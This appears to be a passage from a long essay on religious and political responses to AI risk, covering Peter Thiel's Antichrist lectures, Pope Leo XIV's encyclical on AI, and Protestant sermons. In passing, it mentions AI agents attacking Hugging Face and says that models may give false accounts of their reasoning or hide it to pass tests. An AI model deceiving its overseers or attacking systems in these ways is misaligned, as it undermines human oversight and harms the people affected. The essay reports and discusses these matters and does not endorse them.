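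The other important idea is the katechon, Greek for "that which restrains". In 2 Thessalonians 2:6–7, Paul writes that something is holding back the "lawless one" until his time comes. Paul never explains what it is, as a theologian writing for USC Dornsife notes, and later Christians proposed the Roman Empire, the Church and the Christian state. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who allied himself with the Nazis in 1933, revived the idea. Genealogies of Modernity's *Holding Open the Present* quotes a 1947 notebook entry in which he wrote that the katechon's place "has never been unoccupied". Thiel encountered Schmitt through the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, who had written about Schmitt to refute him, according to Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*.

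Thiel calls the United States "the natural candidate" for both katechon and Antichrist, because it is the power best able to resist a world state or become one. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with him, considers this one of Thiel's deepest points.

The idea of a restrainer is itself dangerous, because anyone who believes that only their country stands between humanity and the Antichrist can excuse almost anything it does. In the lectures, Thiel praised the CIA of the 1960s to 1980s as a "rogue thing" and spoke approvingly of an anti-communism that permitted "some pretty bad stuff". He also takes the restrainer, his defence against emergency government, from Schmitt, a theorist of emergency government best known for the doctrine that the sovereign is whoever decides when to suspend the rules.

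### The argument without the theology

Someone with no knowledge of the Bible can believe that governments tend to keep the powers they acquire in a crisis. The usual definition of existential risk covers the worst version of Thiel's fear, a world tyranny that nobody could overthrow. To that extent, Thiel and the people he calls "legionnaires" worry about similar dangers but disagree about which catastrophe is more likely.

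The theology adds the claim that this tyranny, unlike ordinary ones that eventually fall, would be the last event before the end of history. It also holds that the worst ruler will look like the best, so evidence of good intentions is no longer reassuring. And it casts opponents in a policy dispute as servants of absolute evil. None of this makes the fourth step, from a world government to one with total power, any more probable.

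Thiel's argument leaves out most of the steps between an AI treaty and a world state. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, inspectors visit civilian nuclear plants in most countries, but they have no army and levy no taxes. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and went on to build bombs, so the treaty's record suggests weakness more than a drift towards tyranny. An AI treaty could have similar limits, such as a single subject, inspectors from rival states, an expiry date and a right to leave.

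Thiel could reply, with some reason, that AI is harder to contain than uranium. As algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to train a system of a given ability, so inspectors enforcing a ban would have to watch ever smaller computers. The right to leave a treaty also means little if leaving brings an air strike, as it could under the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want. These are good reasons to argue over how far inspectors may go, but they don't show that inspection leads to a world government.

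Tyranny could also come from a government or company that controlled a superintelligence, which might not need a treaty to rule everyone else, as Amodei warned in January. In that case, a ban on superintelligence would deny the Antichrist his most useful tool.

### Whether anything could count against it

Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit priest and senior official in the Vatican's department for culture and education, argues that Thiel has made his position impossible to refute. He compares it to asking a man whether he has stopped beating his wife, because anyone who answers Thiel by calling for moderation or shared institutions is speaking of peace and safety, and so confirms the prophecy (interview with Gressani, *Pourquoi l'Église de Léon XIV dit non*, 2026).

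Several of Thiel's remarks support the charge. He writes in the July essay that almost nobody is talking about the Antichrist, and that Christians of the past would have taken this silence as a sign that the Antichrist was near. Yet he also treats plenty of talk about catastrophe as a sign. According to the transcripts in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize'*, he suggested in San Francisco that the Antichrist would conquer the world by about 33, the age at which Jesus and Alexander the Great died, but then said that "66 is the new 33". He also said that some "wannabe Antichrists" long for the Nobel Peace Prize. President Trump was campaigning for it at the time, but Thiel's spokesman said that Thiel did not think Trump was the Antichrist, and that Trump's critics could not make the case that he was.

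The failure of past attempts to identify the Antichrist should also carry some weight. Thiel and Wolfe list earlier suspects, including Nero, Muhammad, several popes, Peter the Great, Napoleon and Franklin Roosevelt, and the world outlasted all of them. Thiel can call them "types", forerunners who share the Antichrist's features, but doing so treats every failed identification as a partial success.

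In Rome, Thiel gave some figures that sound more testable. Spadaro reports that he put the chance of a third world war well below 20%, that of a just peace at perhaps 20%, and that of an "unjust peace", in which people give up freedom for calm, at 60%. These resemble the estimates of the people Thiel calls legionnaires and are similarly hard to test. Spadaro mentions no deadline for them, and people will disagree about whether a given peace is unjust. The secular argument is easier to test. It implies that agencies set up to control dangerous technologies will steadily acquire unrelated powers and become harder to leave, and historians could check that against the records of nuclear inspectors, drug regulators and similar bodies.

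### Replies from theologians

Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan friar who signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, described Thiel's work in an essay as "a sustained act of heresy against the liberal consensus". Heresy normally means departing from a church's teaching, so Benanti was using a religious accusation to defend a secular order. Thiel complained that a priest had wondered publicly whether to burn him at the stake. He was reacting to the essay's title, which, as Yuin Labs' *Termites* explains, echoes Simone de Beauvoir's essay on the Marquis de Sade and does not call for burning anyone.

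According to the Vatican journalist Sandro Magister's summary in Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic?* (2026), Benanti attributes to Thiel the view that only "a despotic world government" can save humanity. Thiel told his audiences the opposite. Benanti is more persuasive when he argues that institutions that buy Palantir's software implicitly accept a view of society as a crowd that cannot govern itself and needs an elite to watch over it.

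Spadaro (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Rome*, accepts that Thiel quotes the verse he relies on exactly and that "peace" can be a cover for injustice. He gives Gressani the example of Yalta, where the Allies bought stability in Europe by leaving half of it in subjection. But he argues that Paul was attacking complacency. The Greek word for safety, *asphaleia*, suggests firm ground underfoot, and Paul was warning people who thought they had everything under control and no longer needed saving. On this reading, the verse hardly describes Yudkowsky, who says that everyone is about to die, and better describes an executive who promises that superintelligence will arrive uneventfully.

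Farrow's objection, if correct, is the most serious one for the theology. He writes that "deploying Christian symbols to express a thought does not make the thought Christian", and he denies that "Antichrist or Armageddon" is a biblical choice. In the Bible, he argues, Armageddon is "Antichrist's doing and Antichrist's fate". The two come together, so nobody can escape one by risking the other, or avoid both by inventing things faster. Farrow also thinks that Thiel and Wolfe have cast the technology entrepreneur as the katechon. He says Paul was concerned with lawlessness and the lust for power, which entrepreneurs feel too.

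Farrow and Spadaro both complain that Christ is missing from Thiel's account. According to Spadaro, Thiel told his Rome audience at the outset that he would not say much about Christ. Spadaro also objects to the absence of the Church, prayer and the poor. Thiel calls himself "a small-o orthodox Christian", and Spadaro allows that he may well be sincere. Leaving Christ out still matters, because Christians traditionally expect him to defeat the Antichrist, whereas Thiel assigns much of that work to technology.

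### Self-interest and sympathetic readers

Lichtenberg describes Thiel's Antichrist as "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio". Thiel has money in Palantir, which sells surveillance and data analysis to governments, and in many other technology companies. Spadaro adds that a world of rival armed powers is good for Palantir's business. Neither thinks this proves bad faith, and an argument isn't false just because the person making it profits from it. But Thiel's argument fits his financial interests closely enough that a listener should ask for better evidence than his reading of old books.

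The charge is also complicated by Palantir's business. Governments that build a surveillance state are its natural customers, so a campaign against such states runs partly against the company's interests. Thiel admitted in the lectures that companies like PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted". He said they would never be entirely aligned with Washington, but that is a weak assurance if the surveillance state is as dangerous as he thinks.

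An article in the libertarian magazine Reason sets aside the prophecy and calls the lectures "surprisingly libertarian". Its writer emphasises Thiel's warnings about financial surveillance and about a "caesaropapist" state, in which one authority rules both church and government. The writer thinks Thiel's refusal to give a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist is perhaps the most libertarian thing about him. But without such a formula, someone who accepts the whole argument learns which proposals to distrust and not how to stop an engineered plague or a runaway AI, dangers that Thiel agrees are real.

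Lonsdale, who himself attacked fear of AI in September 2026, treats the Antichrist as a model for thinking about power. He argues that people try to understand a hard problem by starting from a concept and improving it, and that nobody needs to believe in a beast with ten horns to learn from Daniel or Revelation. He says Thiel leaves open how much of it he believes. This is probably the best defence of the lectures, but a model can be wrong, and people who use one ought to say when they would give it up. And if the Antichrist is only a model, it is hard to justify calling living people his legionnaires.

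### The quarrel with the popes

Thiel was uneasy about papal influence before he took his lectures to Rome. In San Francisco he worried that Vice President J.D. Vance, a Catholic convert whose Senate campaign he had helped fund with $15 million, was "too close to the Pope". He hoped for more conflict between the two men because he feared the fusion of religious and political power.

On 30 June 2026, at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, Thiel accused Pope Leo XIV of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent". Leo's recent encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls for the regulation of AI. Thiel argued that American policymakers might listen to the pope while Chinese leaders would not, so the encyclical would slow only American AI development. The audience laughed. Faggioli told the National Catholic Reporter that the remark showed a wartime mentality, in which "whoever is not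 working with us is working for the enemy".

Apart from the insult, this is an ordinary argument about unilateral restraint, much like the one Amodei made in January. It has some force against rules that bind only American companies. But making a moral appeal doesn't mean someone is working for the people who ignore it.

*The Pope and the Antichrist*, published about two weeks later, doesn't mention Leo. Thiel and Wolfe argue that Benedict XVI, who died in 2022, believed he was living in the end times and mostly kept it to himself. Their best evidence is a 2015 letter in which the retired pope wrote that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding". They think he may have kept quiet earlier because he feared that apocalyptic predictions would fulfil themselves, which is close to Amodei's complaint about doomerism. Thiel and Wolfe raise and reject the possibility that Pope Francis was an Antichrist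 figure, though the National Catholic Reporter says the essay insinuates that he was. They conclude that Benedict suspected Hans Küng, a liberal theologian and former colleague of his at Tübingen.

They object to Küng because he wanted peace among nations through dialogue among religions, and because Solovyov's Antichrist also promised peace and held an honorary degree from Tübingen. Reviewers disagree about their reading of Benedict. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts the claim about the end times, while the Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands him. Küng's project had no police force and no power to tax. If interfaith dialogue can count as the Antichrist's work even without those powers, an AI treaty with inspectors very likely would too.

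Thiel's objections leave almost no form of AI regulation that he could support. He opposes national rules because he thinks they help China, and international ones because he thinks they prepare the way for a world state. An agreement that bound both the United States and China would address his worry about China, but if it were strong enough to do that, with inspectors in both countries' data centres, it would be the kind of institution he expects the Antichrist to inherit.

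## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence

*Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") is the encyclical that led Thiel to call the pope a Chinese communist agent. It is about 42,000 words long and doesn't discuss AI directly until paragraph 97. An encyclical is a papal letter, traditionally addressed to bishops and the wider Catholic world. Encyclicals are among the Church's most authoritative teaching documents, according to Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical*. The Vatican can't write safety standards or police data centres, though, so Leo has to rely on persuasion.

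Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026 and released it on 25 May. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended industrial workers against their employers and rejected the socialists' case against private property. Leo XIV had already said that he took his name partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution. He therefore treats AI as a question about work, property and power, which explains why people who fear human extinction from AI found so little in the text.

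### *Antiqua et nova* and the idol that talks

Sixteen months earlier, under Pope Francis, the Vatican (2025) had published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on AI. Its most distinctive pages are about idolatry. Psalm 115 mocks idols because they have mouths but can't speak. Paragraph 105 warns that AI may be "even more seductive than traditional idols" because it can speak, or seems to. A bracketed "cf." in the same sentence refers the reader to Revelation 13:15, where the statue of the beast talks and has everyone killed who refuses to worship it, but the note doesn't discuss the verse. Thiel takes his mark of the beast from the next two verses.

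The Vatican's 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova* argues that people who treat AI as a god are really worshipping humanity, which becomes "enslaved to its own work". Paragraph 106 quotes the Book of Wisdom, which says a craftsman is better than the idol he makes because he has life and it never will. As in Isaiah's story of the log, the mockery depends on the idol being helpless. It applies to someone who prays to a chatbot, but it doesn't reassure anyone who expects a superintelligence to act on its own, since a machine could do that without being alive.

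*Antiqua et nova* also discusses the risk of human extinction. It reports in paragraph 101 that some researchers see an "existential risk" in AI that could threaten the survival of "even humanity itself", and it says this danger "demands serious attention". It raises the danger while discussing autonomous weapons, however, and in the next paragraph it calls misuse by malicious people the more pressing concern. Paragraph 104 mentions artificial general intelligence by name.

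In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo condemns an "idolatry of profit". This directs the charge of idolatry, previously made against users who adore a machine, at the companies that sell it.

### Babel and the walls of Jerusalem

Leo begins with two building projects from the Bible, in paragraphs 7 to 10. The first is in Genesis 11, where people who share one language build a city and a tower reaching to heaven because they want to make a name for themselves and are afraid of being scattered. God confuses their language, and they scatter. Leo sees the sin of Babel as pride, the wish to be secure and great without God, and he links it to a unity that makes everyone the same.

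The other project is the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls in the fifth century BC. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, inspected the ruins and then gave each family or trade its own stretch to repair. Goldsmiths and perfume makers worked alongside priests.

Both cities needed builders, so Leo says the choice is not between yes and no to technology. He asks who is building, for whose benefit, and whether the people affected take part. In chapter five, he likens the race for supremacy to Babel. He sees the race as part of a "culture of power", which he contrasts with a "civilization of love".

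Nehemiah is a slightly awkward model for disarmament and diversity, because his builders worked with weapons to hand and he later beat men whose children couldn't speak the language of Judah. He suits Leo's economics better. When poor families complained that they had mortgaged their fields to buy grain, Nehemiah made the nobles give the fields back.

The pair of images also depends on the assumption that there is a good way to build. For hospital software there surely is. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this for superintelligence, which they think would kill everyone no matter how humbly its makers worked or how many families shared the job. Leo's images don't help settle that disagreement, because bricks and stones don't act on their own as a superintelligence might.

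### What the social principles ask of AI companies

Catholic social teaching judges an economy by a few general principles, and Leo explains them before applying them to AI. Human dignity is the basic principle. Just Tech names the common good, the universal destination of goods, subsidiarity, solidarity and social justice as the background to his demands. His main demands on companies are in paragraphs 108 and 109, and others are in nearby paragraphs and chapter four.

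| Principle | Meaning | A matching demand |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Every person has the same worth, whatever they can do | Nobody should leave it to an algorithm to select who is "worthy" (103) |
| Common good | Society should let all its members flourish | AI monopolies must come into the open and serve everyone (109) |
| Subsidiarity | The smallest group able to make a decision well should make it | Communities must not simply live with decisions made elsewhere (108) |
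| Solidarity | People answer for one another, and first for the weakest | Companies must not build AI on badly treated human labour (chapter four) |
| Universal destination of goods | God meant the earth's goods for everyone, so owners have duties | Companies must not treat data as something to sell off (108) |

The last principle is the least familiar and perhaps the most radical. Thomas Aquinas concluded from it that a starving man who takes bread isn't stealing. AI companies trained their models on an enormous amount of other people's writing, so under this principle they have a weak claim to keep all the gains, even if all their contracts are valid.

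Subsidiarity allows a higher body to act when lower ones can't, so it doesn't rule out global rules for AI. A town can decide whether its schools use chatbots, but it can't protect itself from a superintelligence trained on another continent, so subsidiarity would allow a treaty on superintelligence.

In *RTMH*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the encyclical paragraph by paragraph and criticises its economics. He thinks that forcing companies to create and preserve jobs does far more damage than taxing them and giving people money. He also objects to paragraph 103, arguing that strict rules often help the poor, who lack connections and are mistrusted. His example is the SAT, an American university entrance test that many universities dropped in the name of equality. He argues that poorer applicants lost places as a result. This is a fair point against preferring human judgement as such, but it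 doesn't count against Leo's demand in paragraph 105 that people be able to challenge a decision, since candidates can challenge an exam mark.

A Catholic critic in UnHerd (2026) finds Leo XIV too polite. Leo XIII wrote in 1891 of a "small number of very rich men", and Pius XI wrote in 1931 of a "despotic economic dictatorship". The critic thinks Leo XIV's "more decorous tone" makes the encyclical feel like a beginning rather than a definitive statement.

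### "Cultivated" systems without a conscience

In paragraph 98, Leo writes that current AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers create a framework within which the intelligence "grows" rather than designing every detail. He concludes that the subject needs scientific research as well as moral and spiritual discernment, which in Catholic usage means patient and prayerful judgement about what to do.

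The metaphor of "growing" AI comes from the AI laboratories themselves. Amodei used it in his January essay, and in 2025 he credited the idea to Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its research into what happens inside models. Amodei compared the process to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria. Olah used the metaphor again at the encyclical's presentation, where he said that engineers understand an aeroplane because they designed every part of it, whereas AI models "are grown" (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, 2026).

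"Cultivated" and "grown" both imply that developers don't fully understand the AI models they make, but "cultivated," Leo's word, suggests more continuing human involvement. A field needs a farmer all year, while bacteria grow by themselves once somebody has prepared the dish. Leo's word therefore suits the encyclical, which goes on to insist on developers' duties. Amodei treats the lack of understanding as a reason to study models and shape their character, while Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as a reason to stop development.

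In paragraph 105, Leo requires that responsibility be clear at every stage, that somebody account for an AI's decisions, and that systems not be opaque. Mowshowitz replies that nobody could meet this requirement for a human mind either, and that it "amounts to a prohibition on such AI decisions". But courts hold judges accountable without examining their brains, by requiring written reasons, naming the judge and allowing an appeal. A bank that used AI to refuse loans could do much the same. The written reasons would be the weak point, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be false, as company insiders told Axios.

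In paragraph 99, Leo writes that AI systems may be said to learn, but they don't grow through "choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity" as a person does. He describes their learning as "a form of statistical adaptation" that draws on data and feedback. He grants that it can work very well, but thinks it involves no inner growth. He also says that a machine has no conscience with which to tell good from evil.

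Critics objected to this paragraph more than to any other. Dean Ball, who later attacked the "silent consensus" as an OpenAI executive, called its "axiomatic denial of AI cognition" a "punt of the highest order", meaning an evasion. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, agrees that Leo mostly asserts this denial without arguing for it. He thinks it excludes AI from both moral concern and "the group of minds that we have to model as minds". Others answered that Ball was criticising the pope for being Catholic, and the journalist Matthew Yglesias remarked that the Church had held such views before Western academics did. The UnHerd writer, who shares the Catholic view of the intellect, still thinks Leo explains it too briefly to affect the debate over AI consciousness.

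Three separate questions are mixed together here: whether AI has an inner life, whether people owe it anything, and whether it is dangerous. Leo could be right about AI's inner life, and its danger would still be an open question. A system can hide its reasoning to pass a test without any inner growth. If anything, a very capable agent is more frightening without a conscience than with one, and Leo could have said so in paragraph 99.

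### Alignment chosen by a few

Leo disagrees most sharply with the laboratories in paragraph 107. He says that asking for "the so-called 'alignment' of AI with human values" is not enough, and that people must also be able to debate the ethical frameworks and judge them by common standards of justice. If they can't, he warns, the morality of whoever controls AI will become "the invisible infrastructure of these systems".

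The constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude is the obvious example. Anthropic publishes it, so anyone can discuss it, which meets part of Leo's condition, but the company decides what goes in. The definition of alignment refers to what a system's makers or humanity intend, and Leo objects to treating the makers' intentions as sufficient. A model that did exactly what its makers wanted would succeed as engineering but might still be unjust to everyone else.

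Leo's objection that a few people would impose their morality on everyone else applies only if alignment works. Evan Hubinger said in September that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. If nobody finds one, the machine won't follow the morality those few people choose. Safety researchers regard this as the first problem, ahead of the one Leo raises, and he passes over it.

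Leo wants a politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Mowshowitz calls this "milquetoast" and "obstructionist". He says Leo would slow diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use, and that this "helps no one". Keeping AI out of a benefits office might help the claimants, whom Leo had in mind, though it does nothing about a dangerous training run. In paragraph 106, Leo calls slowing down "an exercise of responsible care for the human family".

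### "Disarming" AI

"Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed," Leo writes in paragraph 110. He means this to apply beyond weapons, and wants companies and states to give up what he calls the "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets" for commercial or geopolitical dominance. Just Tech explains disarmament here as discarding "the mentality of domination".

At the presentation, Leo warned of AI as an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death" (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026). He also said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must be at the service of all. The 2023 statement on extinction compared AI to nuclear war, whereas Leo compared it to the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The Holy See was a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes that use and sends inspectors to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs.

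Levin, in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, reads paragraph 110 as direct support for international efforts on the safety of artificial general intelligence, because it rejects the arms-race thinking that raises the risk for everyone. Mowshowitz thinks Leo has picked the wrong target and should have asked for an agreement on the most advanced AI. Levin is right about the effect, since laboratories that stopped racing would have more time for safety work, whatever their motive for stopping. But Leo objects to the race because it is a struggle for power. The paragraph therefore might not apply to a single company building superintelligence slowly, with no rivals, though the demand to expose monopolies still would.

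In paragraph 111, Leo holds developers responsible for their design choices. He names both the people who write the code and the companies that employ them, whereas the 2023 statement named nobody as responsible. In chapter five he again tells researchers to answer for the moral consequences of their work, so an engineer who accepts his view can't use the excuse that a competitor would have done the same.

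### Transhumanism as salvation by technology

Paragraphs 115 to 117 are about transhumanism and the related idea of posthumanism, which would merge human beings with machines. Leo treats both as a promise of technical "salvation". The word is more exact than most religious accusations in this debate, because Christians understand salvation as rescue from sin and death, and some transhumanists hope to abolish death.

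Leo draws on a March document from the International Theological Commission (2026), a group of theologians who advise the Vatican. The document's conclusion is titled "The gift of divinisation as true humanisation". Divinisation is the ancient Christian teaching that God lets people share in his own life. Catholics and transhumanists can therefore agree that human beings may become more than they are, but Catholics expect to receive this as a gift from God and think that those who try to manufacture it are repeating the mistake of Babel.

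Leo accepts that relieving suffering is right but holds that people flourish "not despite" their limits but often through them. Mowshowitz finds it "pretty rich" for a pope who promises eternal heaven to say that being finite doesn't diminish us. The Catholic answer, which an atheist has no reason to accept, would be that a saint in heaven is still a creature who depends on God, so hoping for heaven involves no contempt for being limited.

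Leo's other argument doesn't depend on belief in God. He fears that if some people can be perfected, others will count as inferior. This reminds Mowshowitz of "Harrison Bergeron", Kurt Vonnegut's story about a state that handicaps the talented to keep everyone equal, though Leo proposes nothing of the kind. The difficulty is Leo's own premise that dignity has nothing to do with ability, which implies that an enhanced neighbour can't reduce anyone else's dignity. But the neighbour might stop respecting it, and that fear is reasonable given how many societies have treated disabled people.

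### Loss of control and extinction

The chapters most relevant to the dangers that worry Hubinger or Christiano are chapter three, on AI, and chapter five, on war. Chapter three comes closest to those dangers in paragraph 110, where Leo says he wants to keep technology from dominating humanity. The threat he describes there comes from competing companies and states, and he does not mention a machine with aims of its own.

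Chapter five discusses the loss of control over weapons and mass death caused by human beings. Leo writes that autonomous weapons are slipping from human control and that no machine may make a lethal or irreversible decision. He says a particular person must answer for each such decision, and the system must keep a record that lets investigators reconstruct what happened. "Speed and efficiency" should never be the supreme motive for these decisions. He also fears that leaders are again thinking of nuclear weapons as usable.

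The encyclical does not mention superintelligence, artificial general intelligence, human extinction through AI or engineered pathogens. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* calls the text "woefully dated" and likens its attention to bias, water use and data to that of an AI ethics paper from 2022. It finds this especially disappointing because the Vatican "has done better before", in *Antiqua et nova*, and because the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti had warned against developing superintelligence without enough oversight. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström could forgive Leo's attachment to wage labour for the sake of an alliance against reckless accelerationists. He considers the omission of misaligned superintelligence a worse flaw, though a common one in writing on AI ethics.

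Leo hints at his reasons in paragraph 14, where he says he doesn't want to "fuel unfounded fears". Some readers approved. Field (2026), in *The Pope isn’t AGI-pilled*, thinks there are good reasons for a pope not to mention the superintelligent AI that many insist is coming. The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* praises him for avoiding both "apocalyptic doomerism" and "utopian technobabble". A reader who replied to Transformer argued that nobody knows whether AI progress will continue or level off, and that a warning many people find hyperbolic could backfire.

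This is a decent defence of calm language but a poorer one of silence, since Leo could have repeated the single sentence from *Antiqua et nova* calling for serious attention to the danger without frightening anyone. "Unfounded" also leaves readers to decide which fears he means. Theology may partly explain the silence, because Christians expect history to end with Christ's return, not a robot takeover, but the same belief has never kept popes from warning about nuclear annihilation. The anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* is a likelier explanation. That encyclical is about what owners do to workers, and a successor modelled on it has no obvious place for a danger that would kill owners and workers alike.

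The fears also had less basis when Leo wrote, before the summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months after he signed the encyclical, and Hubinger gave his estimate in September.

### An atheist at the presentation

Olah, whom Fortune (2026) describes as a self-declared atheist and a billionaire, sat beside the pope on 25 May and acknowledged that every leading laboratory, "including Anthropic", works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed commercial and geopolitical pressure, the wish to stay at the front of research, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". Pride is also the sin in the Genesis story of Babel, though Olah's point about it doesn't depend on religious belief.

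Olah concluded that AI needs critics who aren't subject to those incentives, and he asked the Church for help with three questions. The first was about the world's poor. He said AI may displace labour on a very large scale, and the gains will go to a handful of rich countries, since "we do not have a mechanism" for sharing them globally. Leo asks for retraining and new kinds of taxation. Transformer's writer thought Olah explained the problem more clearly than the pope did. The second question was what a flourishing life would look like for families once AI is everywhere.

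The third was about the nature of the models, on which he politely contradicted his host. Olah said that his team keeps finding things that are "mysterious, even unsettling", including internal states that "functionally mirror" emotions such as joy, fear and grief, and admitted that he didn't know what to make of them. The word "functionally" matters because a state can have the effects of fear, such as making a model avoid something, without anybody feeling afraid. His findings therefore don't refute paragraph 99, but they are a reason to hold it less firmly than Leo does.

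Olah also left out extinction and loss of control. He said that "if this technology is coming, it must go well", but, like Amodei in January, he did not address whether it has to come. He invited criticism but did not promise to act on it. Wagman (2026) takes the occasion as a sign that the Vatican and Anthropic agree that AI companies can't govern the technology alone, and asks what they know that governments don't.

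### Silicon Valley's answers

Most of the technology industry said little about the encyclical. In Angelus' *Silicon Valley's reaction to pope's encyclical* (2026), Father Philip Larrey, a philosopher at Boston College who has spent years introducing technology executives to Church leaders, said, "I don't think it's on their radar." Taylor Black, a Microsoft executive who also directs an AI institute at the Catholic University of America, was more receptive. He told PBS that the encyclical speaks to people who work with the newest tools and have begun to wonder what it means to be human.

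The most substantial objection came from David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI. He argued that if governments get sweeping power over AI in the name of safety, they will eventually use it for surveillance and control, which he called "the real alignment problem". *'The Grand Humbling'*, a piece in Letters from Leo, a newsletter devoted to the pope, replied that his position conveniently favours less regulation of firms he invests in. That may be so, but it doesn't answer his objection, and Leo's own principles do so better. Subsidiarity forbids the state to take over what smaller bodies can do, and Leo asks for independent oversight as well as laws. He also condemns mass surveillance outright. He leaves it to politics to settle whether a government with inspectors in every data centre would respect those limits.

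Sam Altman didn't respond to the encyclical, but on the day it came out he told an audience that he saw "a future where intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water", that people would buy "from us on a meter". The newsletter took this as exactly the future Leo warns against. Yet the comparison partly supports Leo's case. Because nobody can do without water, governments commonly regulate what water companies charge and require them to serve poor districts.

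In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Cal Newport describes the AI industry itself in religious terms. He writes that AI executives act as both priest and prophet, appeasing a "digital deity" while warning everyone else of its wrath. He compares one of them to Aaron, who made the golden calf, and to Amos, who announced God's judgment, and he admires the pope for not going along with them. Newport's joke is close to the warning against idolatry in *Antiqua et nova*, but executives who warn about their own products may still be right about the danger.

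Elham Tabassi, who directs the Brookings Institution's AI programme, told the National Catholic Reporter that she didn't expect the encyclical to drive legislation but that it could influence important conversations. *Rerum Novarum* affected legislation indirectly, through Catholic trade unions that cited it and spent decades turning it into labour law.

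## Pastors, churches and other faiths

After the Hugging Face attack in July and the extinction estimate in September, Protestant pastors and writers had to answer worried people without a pope to settle the matter. By October the worry had reached ordinary church newspapers. In *Is AI going to kill us?*, Ross (2026) asked that question of Wes Woodell, a Tennessee technologist who wants to send AI devices that answer questions about the Bible to the people missionaries preach to.

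### Finding AI in the Book of Revelation

Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who told his congregation that "AI wants to be God", began from the Book of Revelation. Jueckstock (2026), a preacher who also teaches programming, did the same in *Technology and the Christian 6*, a sermon given on 12 July. He read out the passage in chapter 13 about the talking image of the beast, which the Vatican's 2025 note mentioned only in passing. Jueckstock called the image "a new thing" because the idols that Old Testament writers mocked could not speak.

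Most of what followed was a lecture on computing, in which Jueckstock explained how a neural network learns to read the digits on a cheque and compared training to a blindfolded man feeling his way down a mountain. He would not dismiss language models as parrots, arguing that a system that can supply the missing word in a passage it has never seen must have "a degree of understanding". He warned of "a spiritually existential crisis" in which people who had replaced God with science and staked their worth on their intellect would see machines surpass it and have no purpose left.

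The church's website summarises the sermon as treating AI as "the modern manifestation of the beast", a stronger claim than any Jueckstock made that morning. He told the congregation that the vision has many interpretations. He didn't mention Hugging Face, and the sermon was the sixth in a series, so he wasn't preaching it because of the news. Later news could hardly refute him either. Revelation 13 calls for patience and faith from believers, and a listener who followed that call might refuse to revere a chatbot but see no need for a treaty on computer chips.

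*The Race to Build a God?*, by the American prophecy ministry Endtime Ministries, tells followers that the Bible "never predicts AI". The ministry is alarmed by concentrated power. It expects ten rulers to hand their authority to the Antichrist, and it takes up Mark Zuckerberg's complaint that some of his rivals talk as though they were "creating God". Thiel fears concentrated power too, but he blames people who want to restrain AI, whereas the ministry is also wary of companies that would keep one superintelligence under their own control. Giving everyone a powerful model would avoid that danger, but more people could then misuse one.

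Other Christians use Revelation to reassure people. Joseph Mattera, writing in The Christian Post, emphasises that the book ends with a renewed creation, not with machines ruling over ruins. He accepts that people can cause enormous devastation, but cites Jesus's promise in Matthew 24 that God will cut the worst days short so that some people survive. If Mattera is right, Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong that everyone would die. Someone who shares his confidence also has less reason to take precautions, though a catastrophe that left only a few survivors would still be bad enough to justify many of them.

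Mattera also thinks that no company, government or scientist has the moral authority to decide whether the human race continues, because that decision belongs to God. This goes further than the secular complaint about consent. The 2025 petition would allow superintelligence to go ahead with scientific consensus and public support. For Mattera, even a referendum couldn't authorise risking everyone's life, because voters have no more right to take that risk than laboratories do.

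A listener in Washington, D.C., who feared superintelligence and thought of Babel, asked N.T. Wright on his podcast whether she was misreading the Bible's promises or her faith was too weak. The Christian Post reports that Wright compared her fear to the fear of nuclear war in the 1950s, and recalled that the great powers had agreed to prevent one. He too believes that God limits the damage sinners can do. But he told her that human beings are responsible for God's world, and said "I want to say no" to AI taking over that job.

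When his co-host asked whether the Antichrist could be an algorithm, Wright blamed such questions on "dispensational speculation", which he said is almost absent from Britain. Dispensationalists divide history into eras and expect the last one to follow a detailed biblical timetable. The Anglo-Irish preacher John Nelson Darby developed the doctrine in the 1830s, but it is now much stronger in America.

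### Whether to believe the laboratories

The American evangelical writer Russell Moore responded much more plainly in Christianity Today in September, in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore, 2026). According to the subheading, the heads of the leading companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control, a claim followed by the question "Why does no one care?" Moore's response does not rely on prophecy or the biblical beast. It separates whether a speaker is admirable from whether he is right, two questions that Christians, like everyone else, tend to confuse.

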